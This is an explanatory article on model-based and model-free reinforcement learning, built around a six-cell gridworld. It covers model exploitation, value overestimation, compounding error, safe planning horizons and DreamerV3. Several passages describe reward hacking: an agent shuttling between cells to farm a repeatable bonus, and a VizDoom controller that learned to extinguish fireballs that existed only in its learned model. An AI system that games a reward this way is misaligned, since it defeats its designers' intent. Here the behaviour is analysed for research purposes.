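# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning: robustness, transfer and the exploitation of learned-model errors

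## What model-based and model-free agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms are either model-free or model-based. A model-free agent learns what to do directly from the outcomes of its actions. A model-based agent also has a model of its environment that predicts what will follow from an action, and it uses these predictions to choose actions or to practise. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make this the first division in their taxonomy of the field.

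The distinction between model-based and model-free agents matters most when the world changes after training, a prediction is wrong, or the reward favors the wrong behavior. A small example that can be worked by hand shows how.

### A world of six cells

```
A   B | C
D   E   F
```

A robot starts each attempt, or episode, in cell A. It can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into the outer edge or the wall between B and C, it stays where it is. Entering C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

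This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

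The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fourth move contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, which is 10 here.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action together, written Q(s,a). True values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Under the best policy in the grid, F has a value of 10, E has 9, B and D have 8.1 each, and A has 7.29.

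### What each agent keeps from one episode

Suppose that on its first attempt the robot happens to go right, down, right and up, and so reaches the goal. Q-learning, a classic model-free algorithm, keeps one number for every pair of state and action. All of them start at 0. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, which combines the reward just received with the best value on record for the next cell. The learning rate α, here 0.5, sets how much of the gap to close. The first three moves change nothing, because the rewards and all the recorded values are 0. The fourth move, up from F, gives

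Q(F, up) ← 0 + 0.5 × [10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 5

The agent keeps only that 5. Its table doesn't record where "up" from F led, or that A borders B. A second trip along the same route raises Q(E, right) to 2.25, and no entry for A changes from zero until the fourth trip.

A model-based agent keeps something else from the same episode:

| Cell | Move | Next cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | B | 0 |
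| B | down | E | 0 |
| E | right | F | 0 |
| F | up | C (end) | 10 |

Without the reward column, the table is a dynamics model, a function from the current state and action to the next state. If transitions were random, the table would record how often each next state followed a given state and action. With the reward column, it is a world model in the narrow sense that *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes to reinforcement learning researchers. Outside that field, according to the paper, people use the term for almost any general-purpose simulator.

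From these four rows, the agent can work backwards from the goal and assign 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 to the moves along the route without taking another step. Without a model, it would need many trips to learn these values. Gammelli and colleagues consider the need for many real interactions the primary limitation of model-free methods, and reducing that need is the clearest benefit of a model.

Many model-free agents, however, keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw extra updates. After this episode, the buffer would hold the same four rows. Moerland and colleagues regard such buffers as a kind of tabular transition model and call the line between the two approaches thin.

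A buffer cannot supply an outcome for a move the robot has not tried, such as "right" from B. A neural network trained on the buffer's four rows will still predict an outcome for that move. Since "right" moved the robot one column over from both A and E, a natural prediction is C, which is wrong because a wall blocks the way. Predictions about untried moves account for much of what a learned model adds to a buffer, but they also cause many of its problems.

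### What a model is for

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, sorts world-model methods by whether they use the model to plan when choosing an action, to generate training data in the background, or only to supply an extra training signal.

An agent that plans at the moment of action runs candidate sequences of moves through its model and compares the predicted returns. Robot engineers often do this by model predictive control. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how the agent executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, then plans again. Replanning lets real observations correct some of the model's errors. In the grid, a robot at E would run "right, up" and "left, up" through its model and find that only "right, up" reaches C. MuZero, a game-playing agent that searches a tree of predicted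 futures, also plans at the moment of action.

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, uses the model between moves instead. Gammelli and colleagues describe its best-known version, Dyna-Q, as a cycle. The agent makes a real move, applies the ordinary Q-learning update, and uses the same transition to improve its model. Then it draws several past state–action pairs, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and applies the Q-learning update to those predicted outcomes. After the first episode in the grid it might draw "right from E". The model returns F and a reward of 0, and the update gives 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25. Plain Q-learning reached that value only on its second trip. To choose a move, a Dyna agent looks up the values in its table. Modern descendants include MBPO, which adds short imagined rollouts to a model-free learner's data, and the Dreamer family, which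 trains its policy on imagined trajectories.

The remaining use of a model is to help train the network that processes observations, and the agent doesn't run the model when it acts or practises. Suppose the robot receives a camera image instead of a cell letter. A network must first compress the image into a vector, and reward alone may be too rare to teach it what to keep. So the designer also trains the network to predict the next vector from the current vector and the chosen action. To predict well, the network has to preserve the robot's position, which the value function also needs. The exception is a network that turns every image into the same vector, which predicts perfectly but is useless. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a common remedy, in which the prediction target comes from a slowly updated copy of the network.

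*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a model's errors affect a planner's choice of the next action, while training in imagination carries them into the policy and the value function. Given the false guess about the wall, a planner at B tries to move right and stays where it is. If it adds the failure to its model, it can go down on its next attempt. An agent that has trained on imagined moves through the wall has a Q-value near 10 for "right" from B and one near 9 for "right" from A. Correcting the model does not change those values, so the agent needs further updates to correct them.

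### A difference of degree

Most model-based agents contain nearly everything that a model-free agent contains. Moerland and colleagues define pure planning as using a model to find a local solution around the current state, which the agent can then discard. They define reinforcement learning as storing a global solution, which is a policy or value function for the whole state space. Under their definitions, model-based reinforcement learning uses a model and stores a global solution. AlphaZero, which has the rules of its board games built in, still learns a policy and a value function. Dreamer has a policy and a critic, and MuZero predicts both policy and value.

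When the two families are compared, therefore, both agents usually have a policy and a critic, and the model-based agent also has a model. If the model-based agent does better, the cause may be the model, a larger network or a better-tuned critic. Only closely matched pairs of agents can separate these explanations.

Model-free agents can also blur the distinction, by learning a world model implicitly or by planning without an explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, with a bounded shortfall from the best possible performance, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof gives a way to recover the transition probabilities from the actions the agent takes for different goals. It assumes that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models,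 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that somewhat less general agents also carry enough information to recover a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys agents that plan when choosing an action and includes a category with no explicit world model.

How much this reduces the contrast depends on how varied the agent's goals are. A Q-learner that has fully mastered the grid with its single goal at C has a value of 7.29 for "right" from B. An outsider can deduce from this that the move leads to a cell worth 8.1. But B and D are both worth 8.1, so the outsider cannot tell from the table whether the robot bumped into a wall or landed in D. Training the agent on other goals as well removes the ambiguity. Gammelli and colleagues note that standard model-free methods learn one task under one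 fixed reward. The theorems do not cover such agents. Even where the theorems do apply, information that an outsider can extract from a policy is not yet a model that the agent can run to compare two plans.

### Four failures that look alike

An agent can disappoint its designer for quite different reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Model exploitation happens when a policy optimised against a learned model scores well in that model because of the model's errors, and does worse in reality. A planner whose model lacks the wall predicts a return of 9 for "right, right" and 7.29 for the real route. It therefore chooses "right, right", and the robot pushes against the wall at B and receives no reward.

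*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In the grid, the route through the wall has a return of 9 under the learned model but 0 in the real world, while the detour has a return of 7.29 in both. The learned model therefore ranks the wrong route first. The definition depends only on how the policies are ranked, so a model can get every return wrong and do no harm if its ranking is correct.

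An agent's own predictions may not show that its policy is getting worse in the real environment. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy trained inside a learned model of a team battle game. As training went on, the policy learned to stop fighting, and its kills, deaths and wins in the real game all fell. No measurement taken inside the model tracked the decline. The model was well calibrated on the games it had learned from, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls.

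The value function can be wrong even without a model. Suppose a neural critic values "left" from E at 9.5, when its true value is 7.29 and "right" is worth 9. The robot then turns back towards D, even though nothing has mispredicted where a move leads. Q-learning is prone to such overestimates because its update takes the maximum over several estimates, which tends to select one that is too high by chance. The result looks like model exploitation, since the agent gets less reward than it predicted. An experimenter can distinguish the two by training the same agent on true transitions instead of predicted ones, which removes the model's errors but leaves the critic's.

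In reward hacking, the agent scores well on the reward as written through behaviour that the designer did not want, and its predictions may all be right. For example, the designer could add a bonus of 2 for every entry into D to encourage that route. Moving back and forth between A and D forever would then return about 10.5, while taking the bonus once and going on to the goal would return 9.29. The repeatable bonus is a loophole, a feature of the real task that makes the hack possible.

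*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes its definition of reward hacking from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. The definition has the same form as the one for model exploitation, but compares two reward functions instead of two transition models. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. For example, suppose the designer rewards the robot for pressing "left", wherever it stands. Errors about where moves lead then cannot change which policy scores best, but the reward may still be quite wrong for the job. So even a perfect dynamics model does not by itself fix a bad reward.

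Poor generalisation appears when conditions differ from those in training. If the wall moves from between B and C to between E and F, a policy that learned the old route still goes down from B and gets stuck at E. A learned model can also generalise poorly, as in the guess about the untried move from B. Exploitation occurs only when optimisation steers the agent towards such a mistake.

### Two hopes for world models

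One hope for model-based agents is that what they learn will transfer to new tasks. Zhu argues that an agent meant for many settings should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to the task at hand. In the grid, if the designer moves the goal from C to D, a complete table of transitions stays correct and only the reward entries need to change, whereas a robot at E that follows the old Q-values moves right, away from the new goal. If the designer moves the wall instead, the transition table is out of date too. Do agents with learned, imperfect models cope better with a changed reward or environment than comparable model-free agents, either at once or after further learning?

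A world model might also make an agent less likely to exploit loopholes in the real task, or it might help the agent find them sooner. Moerland and colleagues list safety among the potential benefits of model-based methods, and designers can at least inspect the consequences an agent predicts before it acts. But a planner with an accurate model of the grid, including the bonus, can find the shuttle between A and D by calculation before it has collected the bonus twice, while a Q-learner has to find it by trial and error.

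## How optimisation finds the errors in a learned model

The planner in the grid pushed against a wall because one wrong entry in its model made a bad route look good. If the error had made that route look worse, the planner would have avoided it and lost nothing. The learned model of a robot or a video game contains many errors of both kinds, and a search for the highest predicted return tends to choose plans that the errors make look better than they are.

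### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0. Its model predicts the return of each with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is unbiased, but the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, and the highest of 100 such draws averages about 2.5. Since the true return is 0, the prediction for the chosen plan is too high by about 2.5 on average. With three plans the average overestimate would be 0.85, and with 1,000 about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decision analysts, who also rank options by uncertain estimates and take the top one.

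A disappointed planner has not necessarily chosen badly. Here it loses nothing, because every other plan was worth 0 too. In corrected simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part of the winner's lead that is not real:

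overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictions, κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are plans (2.5 for 100 plans), and h² is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from real differences between plans. If the real values of the 100 plans vary as much as the errors do, h² is 0.5. The winner's predicted value is then about 3.5 above that of the average plan, but its real value is only about 1.8 above. So when the model is equally reliable about every plan, it is sensible to choose the plan with the highest prediction, even though that prediction is too high.

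The problem arises when the model is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose 50 familiar plans are worth 1 each and the model predicts them perfectly, while 50 unfamiliar plans are worth 0 and the model's predictions for them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any one unfamiliar plan has only a 16% chance of looking better than the familiar ones. But more than 99.9% of the time, at least one of the 50 does, so the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets a return of 0 instead of 1.

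### Where the data runs out

Learned models are unevenly accurate because they are trained on transitions the agent has experienced, which cluster where its past behaviour took it. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) explains why the usual protections against overfitting don't solve this problem. A test on held-out data measures how well a model predicts more data of the same kind, but policy optimisation changes the kind of data. It pushes the agent towards whatever scores well in the model, including regions where the model had little training data.

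*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a good test score is badly misleading. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1 to maximise a predicted outcome. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data comes from randomly assigned treatments, and the decision-maker keeps separate data for evaluation. The optimiser still picks a level where data is sparse and the real outcome is zero, so none of the predicted benefit is real.

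That example has a single decision, but in a rollout the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. A small early error can therefore put the imagined agent in a state that the real one would never reach. The model must then predict what follows from a state unlike any in its data. Researchers call this compounding error.

For a fixed policy, a model's prediction error can grow only so fast. Suppose that for every state and action the predicted distribution over next states overlaps the true one by at least 99%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that after t steps the two distributions over states still overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ, which is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. This bound requires the 99% overlap to hold everywhere, which can't be guaranteed for a learned model once the policy reaches states or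 actions outside the training data.

A longer rollout also gives the optimiser more plans to choose from. With four moves available at each step, there are 16 two-step plans and more than a million ten-step plans. Many of these plans overlap, so their errors are not independent and the figures for 100 separate plans don't apply directly. Still, planning further ahead makes the predictions less accurate and gives the optimiser more chances to find a plan whose predicted return is too high.

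### The same bias in a model-free agent

A Q-learner has no dynamics model to exploit, but it also takes a maximum over learned estimates, which biases its values upwards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate this bias for the case where all the actions in a state have the same true value and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.6 for the four moves in the grid. The update then copies the inflated value into the estimates for earlier states. In practice, the inflation differs between states and actions, so it can change the ranking of actions and make the policy worse, whereas raising every value by the same amount would not.

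*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016) reported overestimation in DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. DQN's values were well above the returns its policy earned, even though the deterministic games and flexible network should have favoured accurate estimates. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell as the overestimation set in. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and an older copy of it to estimate that action's value. This improved scores on several games. However, the two networks are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

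A model-free agent that learns online, while acting in the real environment, has a further protection: it tends to try the actions it overrates, and the results correct its estimates. Suppose the robot's Q-table wrongly holds 10 for "right" from B and correctly holds 8.1 for "down". The robot pushes against the wall, receives 0 and stays in B. The best recorded value at B is still the wrong 10, so the update's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry drops to 9.5. Each further push lowers the entry by another 5%. After five pushes it is about 7.7, which is below 8.1, so the robot goes down.

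The correction is slow because the inflated value feeds back into its own updates, and it isn't guaranteed once a neural network replaces the table. DQN overestimated values even though it was learning online. *For SALE* (2023) also reports bad value estimates for unfamiliar actions in an online agent, although researchers usually expect interaction to remove them. Trial and error only fixes mistakes that the agent acts on, so if an action's value is too low, the agent may never try it and correct the estimate.

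### When no correction comes

Offline learning removes the protection altogether, because the agent cannot add to its fixed set of recorded transitions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that online learning "can be unsafe because it explores", whereas offline learning is unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) isolated the benefit of letting an agent try its own actions. They trained two agents at the same time to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used DDPG, a model-free algorithm with a policy network and a critic, and learned from the same million transitions, but only one agent chose the actions. In every trial, the agent that only watched did much worse, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Since the algorithm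 and the data were the same, the difference must come from the data testing the acting agent's mistakes rather than the watching agent's.

The offline agent's value estimates were still highly unstable when it was given more varied data, a million transitions that another agent had collected with heavy random exploration. Given a million transitions from an expert, it soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, because it overrated them. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how this error can compound. Raising the value of one unfamiliar action in a neural network also tends to raise the values of neighbouring actions, which then inflate the next round of targets. The drift is typically towards extreme actions. In the datasets that *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines, recorded actions average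 about 60 to 80% of the largest possible size, but the actions with the highest learned values almost always lie at the edge of the permitted range.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values for a different decision process, whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the batch. An offline Q-learner therefore in effect optimises against a learned model, even though it never builds one, which makes this failure close to model exploitation. Where the batch has no record of an action, the result depends on the table's initial value.

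A model-based agent cannot correct its model's errors if it trains the model once and never returns to the environment. But many model-based agents alternate between acting, retraining the model on the new data and improving the policy. When such an agent exploits an error, the failure appears in the next batch of real data used to retrain the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore makes too broad a claim when it says that learned models, unlike model-free methods, have no trial-and-error mechanism to correct them.

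Correction can even be quicker with a model. In the grid, the planner needed only one recorded bump against the wall, while the Q-learner needed five. A neural network usually won't learn so cleanly from a single transition. Correction may also be delayed, because the agent may make thousands of policy updates against the old model before it collects new data.

### Two early demonstrations

In 2018 two groups published experiments in which deep neural networks learned both the model and the policy. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. In the task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent earns one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. One network compressed each image. A second, trained on recordings of a player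 that acted at random, predicted the next compressed image and whether the player would die. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned entirely inside the game that the second network simulated.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the virtual monsters from firing. If a fireball had already begun to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case under the title "Playing the Model, Not the Game", stresses that this does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that they had made such exploits easier to find by letting the controller read the model's hidden state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory.

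Their defence was to make the virtual game more random. The model predicts a distribution over next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from that distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the virtual game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
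| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two controllers with nearly perfect virtual scores. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in its harder virtual game, and beat the best earlier entry on the task's public leaderboard, which had scored 820.

At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always sampled the likeliest future, in which no monster fires, so the controller trained in a game without danger whatever it did. The extinguished fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the agent's own movements caused the error. The temperature also needs tuning, and the virtual score can't guide the choice, since it falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at 1.15. The experiment also lacks a comparison between matched agents, because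 Ha and Schmidhuber never trained their controller in the real game.

They did not correct their model, and they wrote that harder tasks would need repeated rounds of data collection. Kurutach and colleagues already used such a loop to teach six simulated bodies to move, from a simple swimmer to a humanoid. In each round the agent collected 3,000 real time steps (6,000 for the humanoid), retrained its dynamics model on all the data so far, and improved its policy on imagined rollouts until predicted performance stopped rising.

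With a single model, predicted performance on the swimmer rose over a round of policy optimisation while real performance fell. Using the same model to decide when to stop early did not help much, because its errors affected the evaluation of the policy as well as its training. Performance improved when 5, 10 or 20 models were trained on the same data and each imagined step was drawn from a randomly chosen one, so that the policy couldn't rely on the errors of any single model. The resulting agent matched leading model-free algorithms with about 100 times less real data. These included TRPO, which the agent also used to improve its policy on imagined data.

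Acting on a few overrated plans is partly how a model-based agent finds out where its model is wrong. In one of their side experiments, they let the agent check its real performance during each round and stop as soon as it ceased to improve. Even though it relied on real performance, this was not the best rule they tried. They judged it overcautious because the policy explored too little, which left the model with poor data to learn from.

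### Why a reversed ranking almost always exists

These experiments leave open whether a better model would remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (by Bhamidipaty and colleagues) shows that, in a strict sense, only a model that ranks all policies correctly would. By the paper's definition, a model is exploitable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to their true returns. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever three conditions hold. The first is that the model and reality each give different returns to at least two policies. The second is that the two rankings differ somewhere, even if only because one has a tie where the other has a preference. The third is that the set of policies contains an open subset, which means that around some policy the agent can shift all its action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the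 set.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities, with its expected return as the height of a surface at that point. The model gives one surface and the real environment another, each with its own direction of steepest ascent. If these directions differ at some point, a small change to the policy there can raise the return the model predicts while lowering the real return. The policies just ahead and just behind in the direction of that change form a reversed pair, in which the policy with the higher predicted return has the lower real return.

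The only exception would be if the directions agreed everywhere in the open subset. But expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement throughout one small region implies agreement across the whole space. The two rankings would then be identical, which the conditions rule out. The result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, so restricting the agent to good policies does not help. It holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies too.

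For a finite list of policies, a mild condition guarantees that a reward function has some imperfect substitute that never reverses the policies' ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that no such guarantee carries over to dynamics models. In their counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never does, and one sometimes does, wherever the agent goes. Every dynamics model ranks these three policies correctly, so there is no imperfect but safe ranking to find, but no exploitation is possible either.

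The theorem shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but an optimiser may never encounter it. Suppose the robot's model has the wall in the right place and makes only one error, predicting that a bump against the left edge of D moves the robot up to A. Some policies that linger at D will then be ranked in the wrong order, but the best route is unaffected, so a planner that finds it does no worse. The difference between the misranked policies may also be trivial. Exploitation is likely in practice because of the selection effect, and the theorem does not measure how strong that effect is.

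The proofs also cover only finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply to robots with continuous joint angles. A particular agent's policies may not meet the open-subset condition, because a small neural network may be unable to make every slight adjustment the condition requires.

The same paper derives the one-way link from model exploitation to reward hacking with a short construction. It takes a reversed pair, keeps the real dynamics and defines a new reward. The new reward for each state and action is set by how much more often the policy that is worse in reality uses it than the better one does, with later visits discounted. For the detour and the route through the wall, with γ = 0.9, the new reward is 9 for each push against the wall and −0.9 for going down from B. Pushing now has a higher return than the detour, so the old and new rewards rank the two policies in opposite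 orders, which is the definition of hacking. No designer would write such a reward, so the link is no evidence that an agent prone to one failure will be prone to the other.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also consider reversals that are large enough to matter. They choose a tolerance ε and count a pair only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. The model's error δ is the total variation distance between its predicted next-state distribution and the true one, for whichever state and action is worst. This distance is the amount of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

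H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps, so a model that is a hundred times more accurate has a safe horizon only about nine times as long.

The better model's horizon is only modestly longer partly because the tolerance is held fixed. At a horizon of 11, the maximum return is 11, so a tolerance of 1 is one eleventh of it. At a horizon of 101, the same tolerance is about one hundredth of the maximum return. If the designer accepted an error of one eleventh of the maximum return in both cases, the formula would allow a horizon of 1,001 for the better model.

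Underneath the formula lies the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality. If the rewards are exact, the original bound is

γδ / (1 − γ)²

When γ = 0.99 and no return can exceed 100, the standard bound on the error in predicted return is 99 for δ = 0.01. For δ = 0.02 it is 198, which is larger than any possible error. Lobel and Parr traced the looseness to double counting. With δ = 0.01, the standard proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They obtained the tightest possible bound by tracking the overlap between the model's state distribution and the true one. Their bound is about 50 for δ = 0.01 and 66 for δ = 0.02.

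The safe horizon follows in one step. If the model misjudges any policy's return by at most B, it can overrate one policy and underrate another by at most B each. It can therefore reverse their order by more than ε on both sides only if B is greater than ε. By the same reasoning, Lobel and Parr show that the return of the policy that is best in the model falls short of the best real return by at most 2B.

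A two-state example shows that the safe horizon can't be improved in general. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can't leave. In the first state, one action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of falling into the second state at each step. The model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action returns 11 and always taking the risky one returns 10, so the model predicts a return exactly 1 higher for the risky action.

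Most errors do less harm than the bound allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the actual reversals for two small examples at an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversal was 4.35 at δ = 0.64, against a bound of 8.52, but only 0.66 at δ = 0.81, against a bound of 8.79. The less accurate model was less exploitable because the harm depends on which policies an error favours.

δ is awkward for learned models because it depends on the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. If a model confidently predicts a way through a wall, δ = 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A low average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can safely plan under this theorem.

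### Shorter horizons for scarce data

If the model is poor, one response is to plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can improve the policy as well as save computation. They separate the discount factor that defines the task, γ_eval, from the discount factor γ that the planner uses. For a model estimated from n samples of every state and action, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p the planner's loss is at most

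(γ_eval − γ) R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √( log(2|S||A||Π| / p) / 2n )

R is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some dynamics. The first term accounts for the loss from short-sighted planning and vanishes when γ reaches γ_eval. The second accounts for the loss from an imperfect model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

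|Π| makes the link with overfitting explicit. A planner with γ = 0 looks only at the immediate reward, so barring ties a single policy can be optimal whatever the model predicts. As γ grows, more policies become candidates. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and for γ close enough to 1 at least 256 of them can be optimal. A longer horizon gives errors in the model more policies to choose between, much as a longer list of plans does.

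Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99. The planners learned their models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of two or three steps, in a task with a horizon of 100. Such random problems probably favour short horizons, because each action can send the agent to any of half the states and its effects soon fade. In the grid, a planner that looked only three moves ahead from A would find no reward.

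Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard their safe horizon as support for the work of Jiang and colleagues, and both results tie a longer horizon to a better model. But the safe-horizon theorem uses the same discount factor for the model and for reality, so it doesn't cover shortening only the planner's horizon. A designer who does that may avoid exploitation and still get a bad policy, because the agent ignores later rewards that count in the task. That loss is the first term in the bound of Jiang and colleagues.

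The trade-off is still visible in current agents. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that varied only the planning horizon of a trained agent, keeping its weights fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8 to 85.8% lower than at the agent's usual six. Some of that drop may come from the search rather than the model, because a fixed number of sampled plans covers longer action sequences more thinly. The agent replans from a real observation at every step, so it never relies on the later steps of a rollout for long.

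The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the accumulated error is small. It learned more efficiently than both the model-based and the model-free agents in the comparison.

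## Training a policy in imagination: the Dreamer family

Dreamer agents also keep their imagined rollouts short, but they use them to train a policy rather than to choose the next move. When the agent acts, it follows the policy without searching. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* later published as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). Across more than 150 tasks, DreamerV3 with a single configuration matched or beat most of the algorithms built for particular benchmarks, and did much better than PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm.

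### One training cycle

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic and a policy network called the actor. All three learn from replayed experience while the agent keeps acting. Suppose the robot in the grid receives camera images instead of cell letters.

The agent draws sequences of images, actions and rewards from its replay buffer. A recurrent network keeps a running summary hₜ of the earlier steps. An encoder combines hₜ with the current image xₜ to produce a compact code zₜ, and the pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) is the model's state.

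Next, the agent trains the world model on these sequences. A dynamics predictor has to guess the code zₜ from hₜ alone, without the image. Other networks take the state and predict the reward rₜ, predict whether the episode continues (cₜ, which is 1 or 0), and reconstruct the image. The loss at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ|sₜ) − ln p(rₜ|sₜ) − ln p(cₜ|sₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ|hₜ,xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ) ])

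L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ|hₜ,xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ|hₜ)) ])

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p stands for the model's predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and sg ("stop gradient") holds its argument fixed. L_dyn moves the prediction towards the code. L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards the prediction, which encourages the encoder to leave out details that are hard to predict. Neither term has any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that the encoder doesn't discard useful information just to make prediction easy. The reconstruction term matters most. Performance suffered more when Hafner and colleagues stopped it from shaping the codes than when they stopped the reward and value terms from doing so.

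Then the agent imagines. It starts from states encoded from real images. The actor chooses an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, the reward predictor supplies a reward, and this repeats up to a horizon of T = 16 steps. The agent doesn't need to generate any images along the way. For each imagined state it computes a target return, in which vₜ is the critic's estimate of the value of sₜ:

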